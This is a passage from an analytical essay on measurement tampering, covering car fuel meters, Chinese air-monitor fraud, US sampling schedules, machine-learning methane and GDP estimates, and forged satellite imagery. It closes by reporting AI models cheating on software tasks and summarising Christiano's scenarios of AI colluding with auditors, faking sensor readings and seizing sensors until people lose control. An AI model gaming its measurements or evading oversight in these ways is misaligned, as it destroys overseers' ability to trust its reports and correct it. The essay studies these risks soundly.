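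Manufacturers must demonstrate the meter's accuracy at type approval and in regular checks on production. These checks help catch honest errors but are weaker against deliberate ones, because a meter could in principle record fuel use accurately during a test and under-record it on the road, just as Volkswagen's exhaust controls behaved differently in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have found a car meter that does this.

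Small errors are harder to rule out. When the ICCT compared trucks' on-board readings with those of a separate fuel flow meter, the on-board readings were about 3.5 percent too low. Only the manufacturers could see how the engine computer processed the data, so the researchers couldn't check whether the processing was as accurate as it could be. If car meters had the same bias, the real gap for conventional cars registered in 2023 would be about 23 percent instead of 19 (1.19/0.965 = 1.233).

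A carmaker that tampered with the on-board meter would want it to record too little fuel, which would make the gap between metered and certified consumption look smaller. Tampering therefore can't explain why the gap is so large, and if it occurred, the true gap is even larger.

Owners can check the on-board meter independently by comparing it with the litres on their fuel receipts. A meter would have to omit about four-fifths of the fuel used to hide the whole gap between actual and certified consumption for plug-in hybrids registered in 2023, and owners would soon notice. Making a 19 percent gap look like 10 percent would require a carmaker to hide less than 8 percent of the fuel. One driver might miss that, but a comparison with thousands of fuel-card records should reveal it.

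The comparisons so far are reassuring. For cars registered in 2023, Spritmonitor drivers' logs show a gap of 12 percent, while the meters show 19 percent. Company cars make up around 60 percent of new registrations in Europe. If their gap is still 8 points larger, a representative mix of cars should show about 17 percent (12 + 0.6 × 8), which accounts for most of the difference. The Dutch research institute TNO (2023) also found the first meter results "well in line" with its own studies of real-world fuel use.

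Readings taken at inspections could reveal a different kind of manipulation, in which a manufacturer alters its data or leaves out the cars that use the most fuel. Inspection readings don't pass through the manufacturer. Each record identifies the car, and lifetime totals can only go up, so the Commission could check the manufacturer's data against them. This wouldn't show whether the meter is accurate, because inspectors and dealers read the same one. Outsiders can't make the comparison until the inspection data are public.

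These checks will matter more if the EU starts to judge carmakers by meter readings. At present a company has little to gain from falsifying the readings, because fines depend on certified values and the utility factor curve is the same for everyone. But EU law requires the Commission to assess whether it could use meter data to adjust each manufacturer's emissions performance from 2030. If it did, a company that understated its readings by a few percent could save a great deal of money.

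## Air-quality monitors within reach of the officials they judge

Local officials often have access to the air-quality monitors by which their superiors judge them, much as carmakers build the fuel meters in their own cars. When Chinese cities began sending their monitors' readings straight to the central government, reported pollution jumped by about a third, although satellites detected no change in the air. Local officials could no longer alter the numbers but still had physical access to the monitors, and several in the city of Xi'an went to prison for stuffing them with cotton.

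These are cases of measurement tampering, which means making a measurement look good by altering the sensor, its surroundings or its data instead of improving the thing measured.

### Blue-sky days

In the 2000s the Chinese government graded cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", days when an air pollution index stayed below 100. From 2006 to 2010 a city earned the full 20 points for air quality if more than 85 percent of its days qualified, and none if fewer than 30 percent did. Between those thresholds, each extra day was worth about a tenth of a point. Good grades improved a mayor's chances of promotion, and the cities reported the pollution data themselves.

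In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) tested ten years of these reports for signs of tampering. They concentrated on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which were the usual reason a city missed a blue-sky day. A city can't control its air quality precisely because the weather affects it, so days just below the cut-off should be about as common as days just above it. If a city reports 60 days just below and only 20 just above, someone has probably lowered some of the figures to get under the cut-off.

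About half the cities had a suspicious break of this kind. Ghanem and Zhang's 2013 draft reports 61 cities with one and 50 with no clear sign of one. Chance alone would produce five or six. They found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom kept a city from recording a blue-sky day. Some cities shut factories for a few days to meet their targets, which would produce a cluster of cleaner days rather than a sharp edge exactly at the cut-off.

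Because a daily average for PM10 needed only 12 hours of readings, a city could cheat by dropping the worst hours and blaming faulty equipment, without inventing any numbers. The test can't show how much pollution went unreported, and it wouldn't detect a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading.

### The switch to automatic reporting

China's reform made it possible to estimate the size of the problem. The government ordered 74 cities to connect their stations to a new national network by January 2013 and another 116 by January 2014. Before the switch, local bureaus collected the data and submitted them without outside checks. Afterwards, the stations used the same PM10 equipment but sent their readings to the central government in real time, and the system raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed.

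*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after the switch.

Many cities switched to the new system on 1 January, when pollution in China is near its winter peak, so Greenstone and colleagues had to rule out a real change in the air. They used two NASA satellites that measure how much sunlight airborne particles block. After they adjusted for season and weather, the satellite measure showed no jump. Monitors at American consulates didn't show one either. The new system also required more hours of data for each daily average, but that alone could not produce the increase.

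Cities varied widely around this average. Of 74 cities with usable data from before and after the switch, 33 had a clear jump, and in 12 the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of tampering in richer cities. The two tests may detect different behaviour, since a city whose pollution is nearly always far above the cut-off can under-report heavily without producing a break in its data at that point.

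### Cotton in the samplers

The station in Xi'an's Chang'an district was part of the new network. According to a case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, it sent its readings to the national monitoring centre every hour. The ministry had hired an outside company to maintain it, and the rules barred unauthorised access. But in February 2016 the station moved to the roof of a university building, and a local official used the move to obtain the key and memorise the password.

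The official was Li Sen, head of the district's monitoring unit. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that Li stuffed the samplers with cotton padding 12 times in about a month, and that three subordinates did it another 12 times on his instructions. Li told the court that the director of the district's environmental bureau had ordered him "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". He also used the live data to time the tampering. On the morning of 6 March, he noticed high PM10 levels, called in an employee and handed over some cotton.

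Readings from nearby stations gave the officials away:

| Time | PM10 at the Chang'an station | Average PM10 at nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | 361 to 213 | 316 to 361 |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. | 188 to 426 | 318 to 310 |
| 6 March, 5 p.m. to 7 p.m. | 426 to 309 | 310 to 304 |

The sudden rise on the second afternoon may have come when someone took the cotton out. The national centre had already noticed the low figures on 5 March, and two of Li's staff then deleted surveillance footage. In June 2017 a court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system, reasoning that the sampler was part of one. Officials in another Xi'an district, Yanliang, went to prison for the same kind of tampering. Their station had recorded about 15 micrograms of fine particles while others in the district recorded more than four times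 as much.

Comparing neighbouring stations catches clumsy tampering at one of them. It would fail if officials blocked every sampler in a city to the same degree, and a 5 percent cut in a station's readings would probably pass as ordinary variation between sites. The convictions are therefore weak evidence of how common subtler tampering is.

### Water sprays and the choice of site

Officials can also lower a monitor's readings without tampering with it, by cleaning the air around it. Davies and Westgate (2017) write that the environmental regulator in Hanzhong, in the same province as Xi'an, reportedly had tanker trucks spray water around monitoring stations in January 2015. In Radio Free Asia's *China Holds Five Officials Over 'Falsification' of Air Monitoring Data*, the activist Cui Sheng described a station ringed by water sprinklers and guessed that officials had turned to water because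 they couldn't interfere with the electronics. This is one person's account, but it fits the incentives that automatic reporting created.

Spraying is harder to punish than cotton because it is also an ordinary way to keep down dust. Delhi's government planned 2,524 more mist sprayers in late 2026 as a pollution measure, as Verma (2026) reports in *Mist spray falls short in Delhi pollution fight*. The measure is not improper in itself, but its effect on official figures depends on where the sprayers stand. A sprayer beside a monitor could improve the reading for a whole district while cleaning the air of a single street. A temporary monitor a few streets away would help show whether that was happening.

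The choice of sites matters even more, and Delhi is a current example. In August 2026 the Delhi Pollution Control Committee began the process of installing 13 new stations (Hindustan Times, *DPCC initiates process for 13 new air quality stns in Capital*, 2026). By early November their fine-particle readings were about 35 percent lower than those of older stations nearby (Hindustan Times, *New stations on periphery cloud AQI data in Delhi*, 2026). One morning the new stations averaged about 350 on the air quality index. Without them, the city's figure would have been between 401 and 403, which is in the worst category, "severe". If the new stations made up a quarter of the network, they would have lowered the city's average by about 13 points.

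This could be innocent, since people live on the edge of the city too, and a network that covers them may be more representative than the old one. India's rules set the number of stations by population and require each monitor to stand 3 to 10 metres off the ground, well back from walls and busy roads (Hindustan Times' *Population, 20m from trees, open on 3 of 4 sides* (2026)). A station can meet such conditions as easily in a clean neighbourhood as in a dirty one. But a test of whether Delhi's air has improved since last winter should compare readings from only the older stations.

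### Monitoring one day in six

Someone who knows when a monitor will run can lower its readings without tampering with it, by cutting pollution at those times. In the United States, many stations have measured particles on only one day in six, because daily sampling costs about twice as much. The EPA published the dates a year in advance. Factories in a county that breaks the national limits face stricter rules, and the local government can lose federal highway money, so both have a reason to keep the air clean on sampling days.

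Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings of airborne particles around 1,193 of these stations from 2001 to 2013. The air contained 1.6 percent more particles on unmonitored days. A natural cause seems unlikely, since weather doesn't follow a six-day calendar. The gap did not appear around stations that ran every day, and it disappeared where a station closed, even though the official calendar continued. After the closures, pollution rose on the former monitoring days and barely changed on the others, so people had apparently been holding it down when the monitor was running.

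The gap was close to zero when a county's air had recently been clean, but it exceeded 7 percent after a month in which fine particles were above the annual limit of 15 micrograms. If a 7 percent gap lasted all year and ground-level pollution followed the satellite measure, a county with a true average of 15.8 micrograms would record about 14.9 and meet the limit.

Local governments seem to have contributed to the cleaner air on monitored days. They were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a day when monitors were running. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Those warnings probably did make the air cleaner, and the monitors measured it accurately, just as laboratory instruments accurately measured the exhaust of Volkswagens whose software had detected the test.

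A later official check broadly supports Zou's concern but disagrees on the details. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covers 2014 to 2020:

| Station schedule | Zou: extra pollution on unmonitored days | Inspector General: extra pollution when offline |
|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
| One day in three | Under 0.3%, not significant | About 9% |
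| Every day | None detected | About 4% |

The two figures cover different periods and also rest on different measurements. The Inspector General's staff used estimates that combine satellite data with readings from the ground stations. Such a model may be able to use a station's own reading on the days it runs but not on the days it is off. That alone could create a gap between those days at a station whose spot is cleaner than its surroundings, or hide a real gap elsewhere. Zou's satellite data don't use the monitors' readings in this way, so the smaller figure is more trustworthy.

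Local agencies operate the monitoring stations, and even those meant to run daily sometimes go offline. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a method for detecting whether agencies skip readings when their own forecasts predict bad air. The Inspector General describes a 2022 EPA analysis that found 79 of 1,343 fine-particle stations were offline more often on high-pollution days. Chance or equipment trouble could explain some of these cases, and the Inspector General found no proof of malice at any particular site.

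The EPA agreed to stop sharing the calendar widely and to screen stations regularly against other measurements. Secrecy will have a limited effect because the local agencies still need the dates. Measuring every day would solve more of the problem. The one-in-six schedule saved only about $12 million a year across the country, by Zou's figures.

Polluters can manipulate continuous monitoring if they see the data live. In 2017 Texas supplied a company with readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and lower the pollution the monitor detected. Oklahoma gave the company's plant there similar access, then withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation. Publishing the readings after a delay would make this manipulation harder, but it would also delay warnings to residents about bad air.

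### Chimneys and embassies

The coal plants whose sulphur dioxide readings didn't match the satellite's also had automatic monitors and uploaded their readings to public websites every hour. The two sets of readings matched much better in regions with milder limits. When Karplus and colleagues looked only at the most isolated plants in those regions, both the monitors and the satellite showed a fall of about 27 log points. The satellite can therefore detect real cuts at coal plants, so its failure to detect any in the regions with the strictest limits is more suspicious.

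If plants in those regions falsified their data, they didn't do it thoroughly. Their own monitors showed them meeting the new limit only about half the time just after it took effect. Many plants were evidently willing to report violations, though some may have understated their size.

Satellites are good at checking changes over large areas, but most don't measure the air people breathe at street level. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of fine particles on Twitter from its own monitor, so the figures didn't pass through local officials. Consulates in Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang followed. The readings were more detailed than the official ones and usually higher. Greenstone and colleagues describe how the readings led the public to doubt the government's figures. China revised its air-quality standards in 2012, added fine particles to its index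 and built the automatic network. The embassy's readings contributed to these changes, as did the attention that the Beijing Olympics and posts by Chinese celebrities had drawn to the air.

A higher reading at an embassy doesn't by itself show that the city is cheating, because one monitor near a busy road can legitimately differ from a city-wide average. The early embassy readings also covered fine particles, while the official index used PM10. Changes over time are more informative, so the consulates' steady readings during the switch to automatic reporting were useful evidence. *Local monitoring stations under report air pollution in China*, a separate study in PLOS One, found statistically significant differences between local and American monitors in five large cities.

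In March 2025 the US State Department stopped sharing air-quality data from its embassies and consulates, citing funding constraints. Local officials had never had access to those monitors, but the checks they provided depended on a foreign government's willingness to pay for them.

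## Machine learning in the sensors and in the reading of their data

Machine-learning software now processes many independent measurements before they are published. An oil company can't tamper with a satellite, but the software that interprets satellite data has to learn from examples. If those examples come from the party being judged, the measurement can lose its independence without anyone touching the sensor. A methane detector trained on images labelled by United Nations analysts keeps most of its independence, while a network trained on official GDP figures can lose nearly all of it.

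### From the design of a sensor to the name of a polluter

Scientists now use machine learning at every step of a measurement, starting with the design of the instrument. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) concerns LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves with lasers. Finding a robust design for such a detector takes thousands of slow optical simulations. A neural network can learn to approximate the simulator, which makes the search much faster. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) takes the same approach. Engineers can easily check the chosen design by running it through the original simulator and then calibrating the finished instrument.

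Software can also choose what a satellite observes. Between July and September 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory demonstrated a system called Dynamic Targeting on a small satellite, CogniSAT-6 (NASA JPL, 2025). *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein et al., 2025) describes how it works. The satellite tilts its camera forward and photographs ground that it will cross 60 to 90 seconds later. Software on board searches the picture for clouds or heat, and the satellite then turns towards the most useful target. Japan's greenhouse-gas satellite GOSAT-2 already steers its main sensor around clouds in a similar way.

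When a satellite chooses its own targets, nobody on the ground can review the choice in time. Outsiders can later check how it biased the sample, but only if the operator keeps the look-ahead pictures and a record of the rejected targets. A satellite programmed to target heat, for example, would photograph lit gas flares more often than unlit ones, although unlit flares release far more methane.

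The next step is to turn the raw signal into a quantity. Google's MAPL-EMIT model does this with data from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station that records 285 wavelengths of light for every 60-metre square of ground. In *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning*, Batchu, Conserva and colleagues (2026) trained the model to estimate the extra methane in each square directly from these readings. A scientist can check a suspected plume without a neural network by comparing its spectrum with methane's known absorption pattern. In 20,000 images where NASA expected few plumes, the model detected 1,513 possible plumes, and only 355 passed this comparison. The other detections, about one for every 17 images, were mostly over hills or dense forest.

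Some new sensors leave outsiders less to check. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Shrink a Lab Spectrometer* describes a chip with 16 detectors whose overlapping signals must be processed by an AI model to produce a spectrum. The Department of Energy's *Intelligent Sensors Directly Analyze and Interpret Information in Light* describes sensors that identify a chemical directly from the current that light produces in them, so there may be no spectrum to archive. Outsiders can still check such sensors, mainly by testing them on known materials.

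After a detector has found a plume, someone has to identify its source. MAPL-EMIT located the origins of simulated plumes to within about 100 metres on average, an error that could still point to the wrong company's tank in a crowded oil field. The UN leaves this step to people, partly because nobody has a complete and current list of who owns which facility, according to *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025). It is also the easiest step to check by hand, because someone can visit the site. After a UN alert in Libya, the operator traced the methane to tanks of drilling mud.

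### How the UN's methane detector works

The UN's International Methane Emissions Observatory alerts governments and companies to large leaks. Its MARS-S2L model searches for them in images from two public satellite programmes, Europe's Sentinel-2 and America's Landsat, which together cover the world about every two days. These satellites weren't designed to measure methane, and a leak has to exceed roughly 2.2 to 2.5 tonnes an hour to have a 90 percent chance of detection.

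The model compares each new image with a similar, cloud-free image of the same place from the previous three months. If a patch of ground has darkened at the wavelengths that methane absorbs but not at others, it may lie under a plume. The model also uses wind data and a map of the clouds. It estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a plume and raises an alert if that probability exceeds a threshold in at least 100 connected pixels.

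Seven analysts labelled the examples by hand, sometimes spending five minutes on one image. They examined 87,929 images of 1,315 sites and found 5,534 plumes. They judged each image from a simple physical calculation of methane, the wind and the ground's appearance. No company's reported emissions went into the labels, so the method hardly relies on self-reported figures. The analysts did use databases of oil and gas facilities to decide where to look, so the model could miss plumes in places those databases don't cover.

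Mateo-Garcia and colleagues tested the model on 43,529 images from 2024, of which 1,813 contained plumes. It detected 79 percent of the plumes and raised false alarms on about 7 percent of the other images. Because so few images contained plumes, false alerts outnumbered correct ones, by about 2,970 to 1,435. At the 697 sites not included in the training data, plumes were even rarer and only 13 percent of alerts were correct. A stricter threshold raises the share of correct alerts across the whole test from about a third to 69 percent, but reduces the share of plumes detected to 58 percent.

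The model is still a great help to analysts. When set to detect the same share of plumes as the model, the simple physical calculation raised false alarms on 69 percent of clean images. To find 500 plumes, an analyst without the model would have to review 22 times as many images.

These detection rates measure agreement with the analysts, who may have missed plumes themselves. Controlled releases provide a better test. The model detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour but only five of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes. It raised no false alarms, though only six of the images had no release.

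### Regions with few labels

The model's performance varies between regions:

| Region | Plumes detected | False alarms on clean images | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 85% | 4% | 27% |
| Turkmenistan | 81% | 8% | 50% |
| Libya | 69% | 9% | 13% |
| Syria | 73% | 15% | 51% |
| Iraq | 71% | 8% | 13% |
| Venezuela | 83% | 11% | 31% |

Syria had the most false alarms per clean image, but half of its alerts were correct because plumes were common there. The figures for Iraq and Venezuela are much less certain than they look. Venezuela's percentages could come from as few as six plumes. If so, one more miss would have lowered the detection rate from 83 to 67 percent.

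Russia and China have so few confirmed plumes that the researchers could not test the model separately in either country. The International Energy Agency estimates that Russia accounts for 14.5 percent of the methane emitted by the world's oil and gas production sites, and Turkmenistan for 2.9 percent. But of the 2,776 plumes that the model detected and the UN reported to governments between January 2024 and February 2026, seven were in Russia and 1,374 were in Turkmenistan. Cloud, snow and dark ground make plumes hard to detect in much of Russia, so a lack of alerts is very weak evidence that Russian companies have few leaks.

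Retraining could widen this difference. The UN regularly retrains the model on newly confirmed plumes, most of which will come from places where it already works well.

### What human review can catch

Analysts check every alert before the UN notifies anyone. They compare the model's outline of the plume with the physical calculation and the original images, and a third analyst must confirm any plume that leads to a notification. The observatory (UNEP IMEO) also tells outside users of its published code to validate every positive result.

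Some of the best evidence that the alerts identify real leaks comes from the companies responsible, which have little reason to admit to leaks that don't exist. A gas facility at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria had been leaking since at least 1999, most recently at about 27,500 tonnes a year. The leak stopped in October 2024 after repeated UN notifications, and the operators confirmed that they had acted on them.

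Reviewing alerts removes false alarms but doesn't find the plumes the model missed. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI flagged 80 to 85 percent of confirmed detections before expert review, so analysts presumably found the rest in other ways. If they stopped examining images without alerts, this share would rise towards 100 percent even if the model got no better. Analysts could guard against this by regularly labeling a random sample of all images without seeing the model's output.

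The workload leaves analysts little time for such extra checks. Montesino-SanMartin, Raunak and Irakulis-Loitxate (2026) report that the UN's alert system notified governments and companies of 3,738 oil and gas plumes in 2025. Analysts had to reject many false alarms to find them. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a second UN model, which searches entire images from EMIT and two similar instruments. On 200 full EMIT images, the version in use raised 1,501 false alarms. At that rate, the 25,000 images that the UN processed in the model's first 11 months would have produced nearly 190,000 false alarms, though analysts can start with the most likely plumes.

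Růžička and colleagues found that giving this model each image's location reduced false alarms, but they left location out of the working version. They feared that the model would memorize where earlier leaks had been and do worse in new places.

### A network trained on official GDP

In *ReGNL*, Musthyala, Kargupta and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to estimate a region's GDP from its average brightness at night, its latitude and its longitude, using location in the way that the UN team avoided. They suggested that such methods could help scrutinise the GDP figures of authoritarian governments.

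The researchers trained the network on official GDP figures. For the main test, they used quarterly figures for the 50 American states from 2014 to 2018, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. For a second test, on Germany, they pooled official annual figures from Germany, Spain, India and China. That pool included Chinese regional statistics, which are among the figures this kind of check should examine.

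Adding the coordinates reduced the average error for 2019 from about 62 percent with brightness alone to 7 percent. These figures leave out the factor of ten by which the paper multiplies its errors. But a state's coordinates never change, and the same 50 states appeared in the training and test data. The network could therefore identify California by its coordinates and learn that its GDP is large. Testing the network on states left out of the training data would have shown how much it inferred from light.

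Musthyala and colleagues emphasise that ReGNL's error stayed at about 7 percent in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit, while an ordinary statistical forecast was off by 15 percent. In the previous quarter, however, the ordinary forecast was off by only 1.2 percent. An error of 7 percent is also far too large for checking a year's growth, because the average exaggeration that Martinez found in autocracies would add only 0.7 percentage points to growth of 2 percent.

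Even a much more precise network would have the deeper problem that it copies the bias in its labels. Training usually pushes a network towards the average label of all the places that look alike to it. Suppose several provinces are equally bright and each has a true output of 100. Some report honestly, while others report 130. The table shows what the network would predict for an exaggerating province:

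| Training labels | Coordinates included? | Prediction | Weight on the report (w) | Apparent exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | No | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| One quarter exaggerated | No | 107.5 | 0.25 | 22.5 |
| One quarter exaggerated | Yes | 130 | 1 | 0 |
| All exaggerated | No | 130 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the prediction is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 130. The third row uses the same labels, but the coordinates let the network distinguish the exaggerating provinces and learn their figures separately. A feature can therefore make the model look more accurate while leaving it useless as a check.

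A network that has memorised a province's figures can still reveal a change in how the province reports. Suppose the province's true output is 100 and it reported 110 during training. If it later reports 130 with no change in its light or true output, the network will still predict 110. The gap will be 20, compared with a true exaggeration of 30, so w is one third.

Training only on honest places reduces w to zero but creates another difficulty. If a network is trained on American states, its training data don't cover China's coordinates or the way its provinces use light, so a gap could just mean that China is different. Martinez's comparison of autocracies with democracies has the same weakness, but Martinez could at least test explanations such as urbanisation one at a time.

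Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, compare the official GDP of 292 Chinese cities directly with their lights, without training a network on GDP. They estimate that local governments overstated growth by 2.3 percentage points on average between 2011 and 2019. However, another team had used a neural network to build the map of lights, and errors in the map could look like misreporting. A second benchmark gave the same estimate, but it relies on the central government's figure for national GDP, so it can't detect exaggeration that is also present in that figure.

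### Why satellite maps of wealth flatten the extremes

Models that estimate wealth or output from satellite images tend to make poor places look richer than they are and rich places look poorer. This happens even when nobody has falsified the labels. When the images leave a model uncertain, the estimate that minimises its expected error is closer to the average.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation the model explains. Musthyala and colleagues cite a model that explained 71 percent of the variation in GDP across mainland China in 2018. If such a model is well calibrated, then

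average prediction = overall average + 0.71 × (true value − overall average)

If the average is 100, places with a true value of 150 would receive an average prediction of about 136, and places with a true value of 80 about 86. A rich town that reports honestly could therefore appear to exaggerate by about 14 points, while a poor district could inflate its figures by about 6 points without creating a gap between reported and predicted values. Anyone using such a map to look for false reports should first correct for this compression toward the average, which requires reliable data on some very rich and very poor places.

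Many wealth maps use household surveys as labels, which avoids relying on GDP figures but introduces the surveys' errors. If rich households underreport their wealth by a fifth, the model will learn to underestimate the wealth of rich neighbourhoods by about a fifth, in addition to the compression.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second opinion is less useful when both parties tend to make the same mistakes, as AI models often do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to the same questions. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models had more strongly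 correlated errors, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

Suppose an oil company uses one model to prepare its emissions report and a regulator uses another to interpret the satellite data, and each misses 10 percent of leaks. If their errors are independent, both will miss a given leak 1 percent of the time. If the regulator's model misses half the leaks that the company's model misses, both will miss it 5 percent of the time. The two sets of figures would then agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right. Two language models might share an error such as the old 98 percent assumption about flares.

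Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so nine judges are equivalent to two if r is about 0.44.

The evidence from language models may not carry over fully to plume detectors, but the UN's second detector shows a similar pattern. The working version averages five copies of the same network, each trained from a different random start. On the 200 full EMIT images, which contained 311 plumes, averaging cut false alarms from 3,565 for a typical single copy to 1,501. But the average found 207 of the plumes, while a typical single copy found 213. Many of the false alarms evidently differed between copies, so averaging removed them,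 but the copies tended to miss the same plumes.

The UN has published its models and training data, which lets outsiders check its work. An oil company can also use the same detector to screen its own sites. The company might then honestly report no large leaks, and the UN would find none either, because both had missed the same plume. A regulator comparing a report with a measurement should therefore ask which models and training data each side used.

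### Forged satellite images

The methods that scientists use to train plume detectors could also help someone forge evidence. Real plumes are too rare to provide enough examples, so researchers add simulated ones to genuine images. Batchu and colleagues made 3.6 million of them. For MARS-S2L, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues calculate how much light a plume would let through and darken the affected pixels accordingly:

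altered pixel = original pixel × share of light that passes through the plume

They also rotate the plume to match the wind and avoid adding plumes on very windy days. A forger could use the same equation to add a leak to a competitor's site, or divide by the same share to erase a leak from an image of their own site. An analyst with only the altered file might well accept it, because it would follow the same physics as a real plume.

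Comparing the file with the original is a much better defence. Sentinel-2, Landsat and EMIT data are in public archives, so even if someone alters a copy, anyone can still download the original. Outsiders may not have access to the original of an image from a private satellite. An image from another satellite can help, but leaks start and stop, so a plume that is missing from an image taken an hour later wasn't necessarily fake.

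AI-generated pictures on social media can fool people about a bombed building or an oil spill, but an ordinary colour picture lacks the infrared readings needed to measure methane. A government or company that offers such a picture as evidence should have to name the satellite and say when it took the picture, so that others can look up the original.

### Testing the software

Controlled releases are the most convincing test of a plume detector, because neither the company nor the software's designers decide the right answer. But they are scarce. MARS-S2L was tested on 17 releases, and MAPL-EMIT on seven, of which it detected five. These samples are too small to show how well a detector works over forests, snow or the sea. Economists have no equivalent test for models that estimate GDP.

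Labels that don't come from the party being judged are more widely available, but they can have their own biases. The UN's analysts may overlook faint plumes, and a model trained on their labels will tend to overlook them too. Simulated plumes avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly where they put them, but how well a model trained on them performs depends on how realistic the simulation is. Using both kinds of label, as the UN does for MARS-S2L, makes it less likely that one source of error will dominate.

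A sceptic can repeat the analysis years later with better software if the raw data are archived and the sensor recorded something a person can interpret. It is also worth running a simple physical calculation alongside the network. The calculation gives too many false alarms to search the world for leaks, but it can expose many of the network's false detections. Agreement between the two isn't proof, because bright ground or thin cloud can cause errors in both.

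All these checks take time, and the amount of data is growing quickly. Batchu and Conserva (2026) expect NASA's next instruments of this kind to increase coverage 30 to 50 times (*Mapping global methane emissions from space with deep learning*). UNRIC says that AI lets the UN's analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, which wouldn't be enough to keep up with that growth. Google has published a global database in which each plume is automatically labeled "lower" or "higher" confidence. These labels are useful for deciding where to look, but a regulator should have a person check the original data before accusing a company.

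## AI systems that can influence the measurement of their own performance

Companies also score the work of AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, the training software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If a system can raise its score by altering the measurement, training can strengthen that behaviour, even if the system has nothing like a motive.

In one set of tests published in December 2026, AI models cheated on software tasks in 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs. Researchers disagree about whether people can keep building measurements that more capable systems can't fool.

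### Christiano's failure stories

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, which is often not quite what they want. For example, rewarding a system for a fall in reported crimes could lead it to prevent crimes or to discourage people from reporting them.

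Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) imagines AI systems running factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand, so people judge the systems by results. The early failures are easy to spot. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while messages from the city indicate that all is well. People respond sensibly by penalising any success that later turns out to be false, auditing the auditors, and adding satellites and many more cameras.

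These repairs work for a time, but they also train the systems to ensure that no sensor reports trouble. At first the easiest way to keep the readings clean is to avoid trouble. Later, AI systems build and maintain the sensors too, so every reading is in effect a self-reported figure. People who want to know whether a factory makes widgets or weapons have to ask another AI system. Eventually the systems seize the sensors, and the readings stay perfect while people lose control or die.

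The story needs several premises:

1. People can't follow what AI systems are doing, so they reward good readings.
2. Training produces systems that pursue good readings and not the outcomes people had in mind.
3. Faking all the readings eventually becomes easier than producing good outcomes, and nobody catches and penalises enough of the early attempts to prevent it.
4. Companies and countries can't stop using the systems without falling behind their rivals.
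5. Research on making AI systems trustworthy doesn't solve the problem in time.

Christiano set the story in a world where the technical problem is harder, and society handles AI more competently, than he expects. He doesn't present it as a forecast, and in the comments on the 2019 essay he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The third premise seems the most open to doubt. Christiano himself argued in those comments that most ways of corrupting sensors pass through stages that show hints of corruption, and that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise these hints. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but "quite late". Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that there would be a long middle period. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI, while people who had lost the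 ability to correct their systems would soon lose nearly all control.

The second premise is also disputed. A system might instead acquire an unrelated goal and score well only to gain influence it could use later. Christiano acknowledges that some researchers would find his version very implausible for this reason. Extra sensors would help even less against such a system, because it could behave well until people could no longer stop it.

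### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, simplified the problem to a case with one camera. An AI system operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the system, called the predictor, works out what the camera would show for each possible sequence of actions. People rate samples of these predicted pictures, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence with the best predicted rating.

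People can follow a simple sequence of actions, but they can judge a complicated one only by the camera image. If a thief takes the diamond while the camera still shows it in place, people will give that image the same rating as if the diamond were safe.

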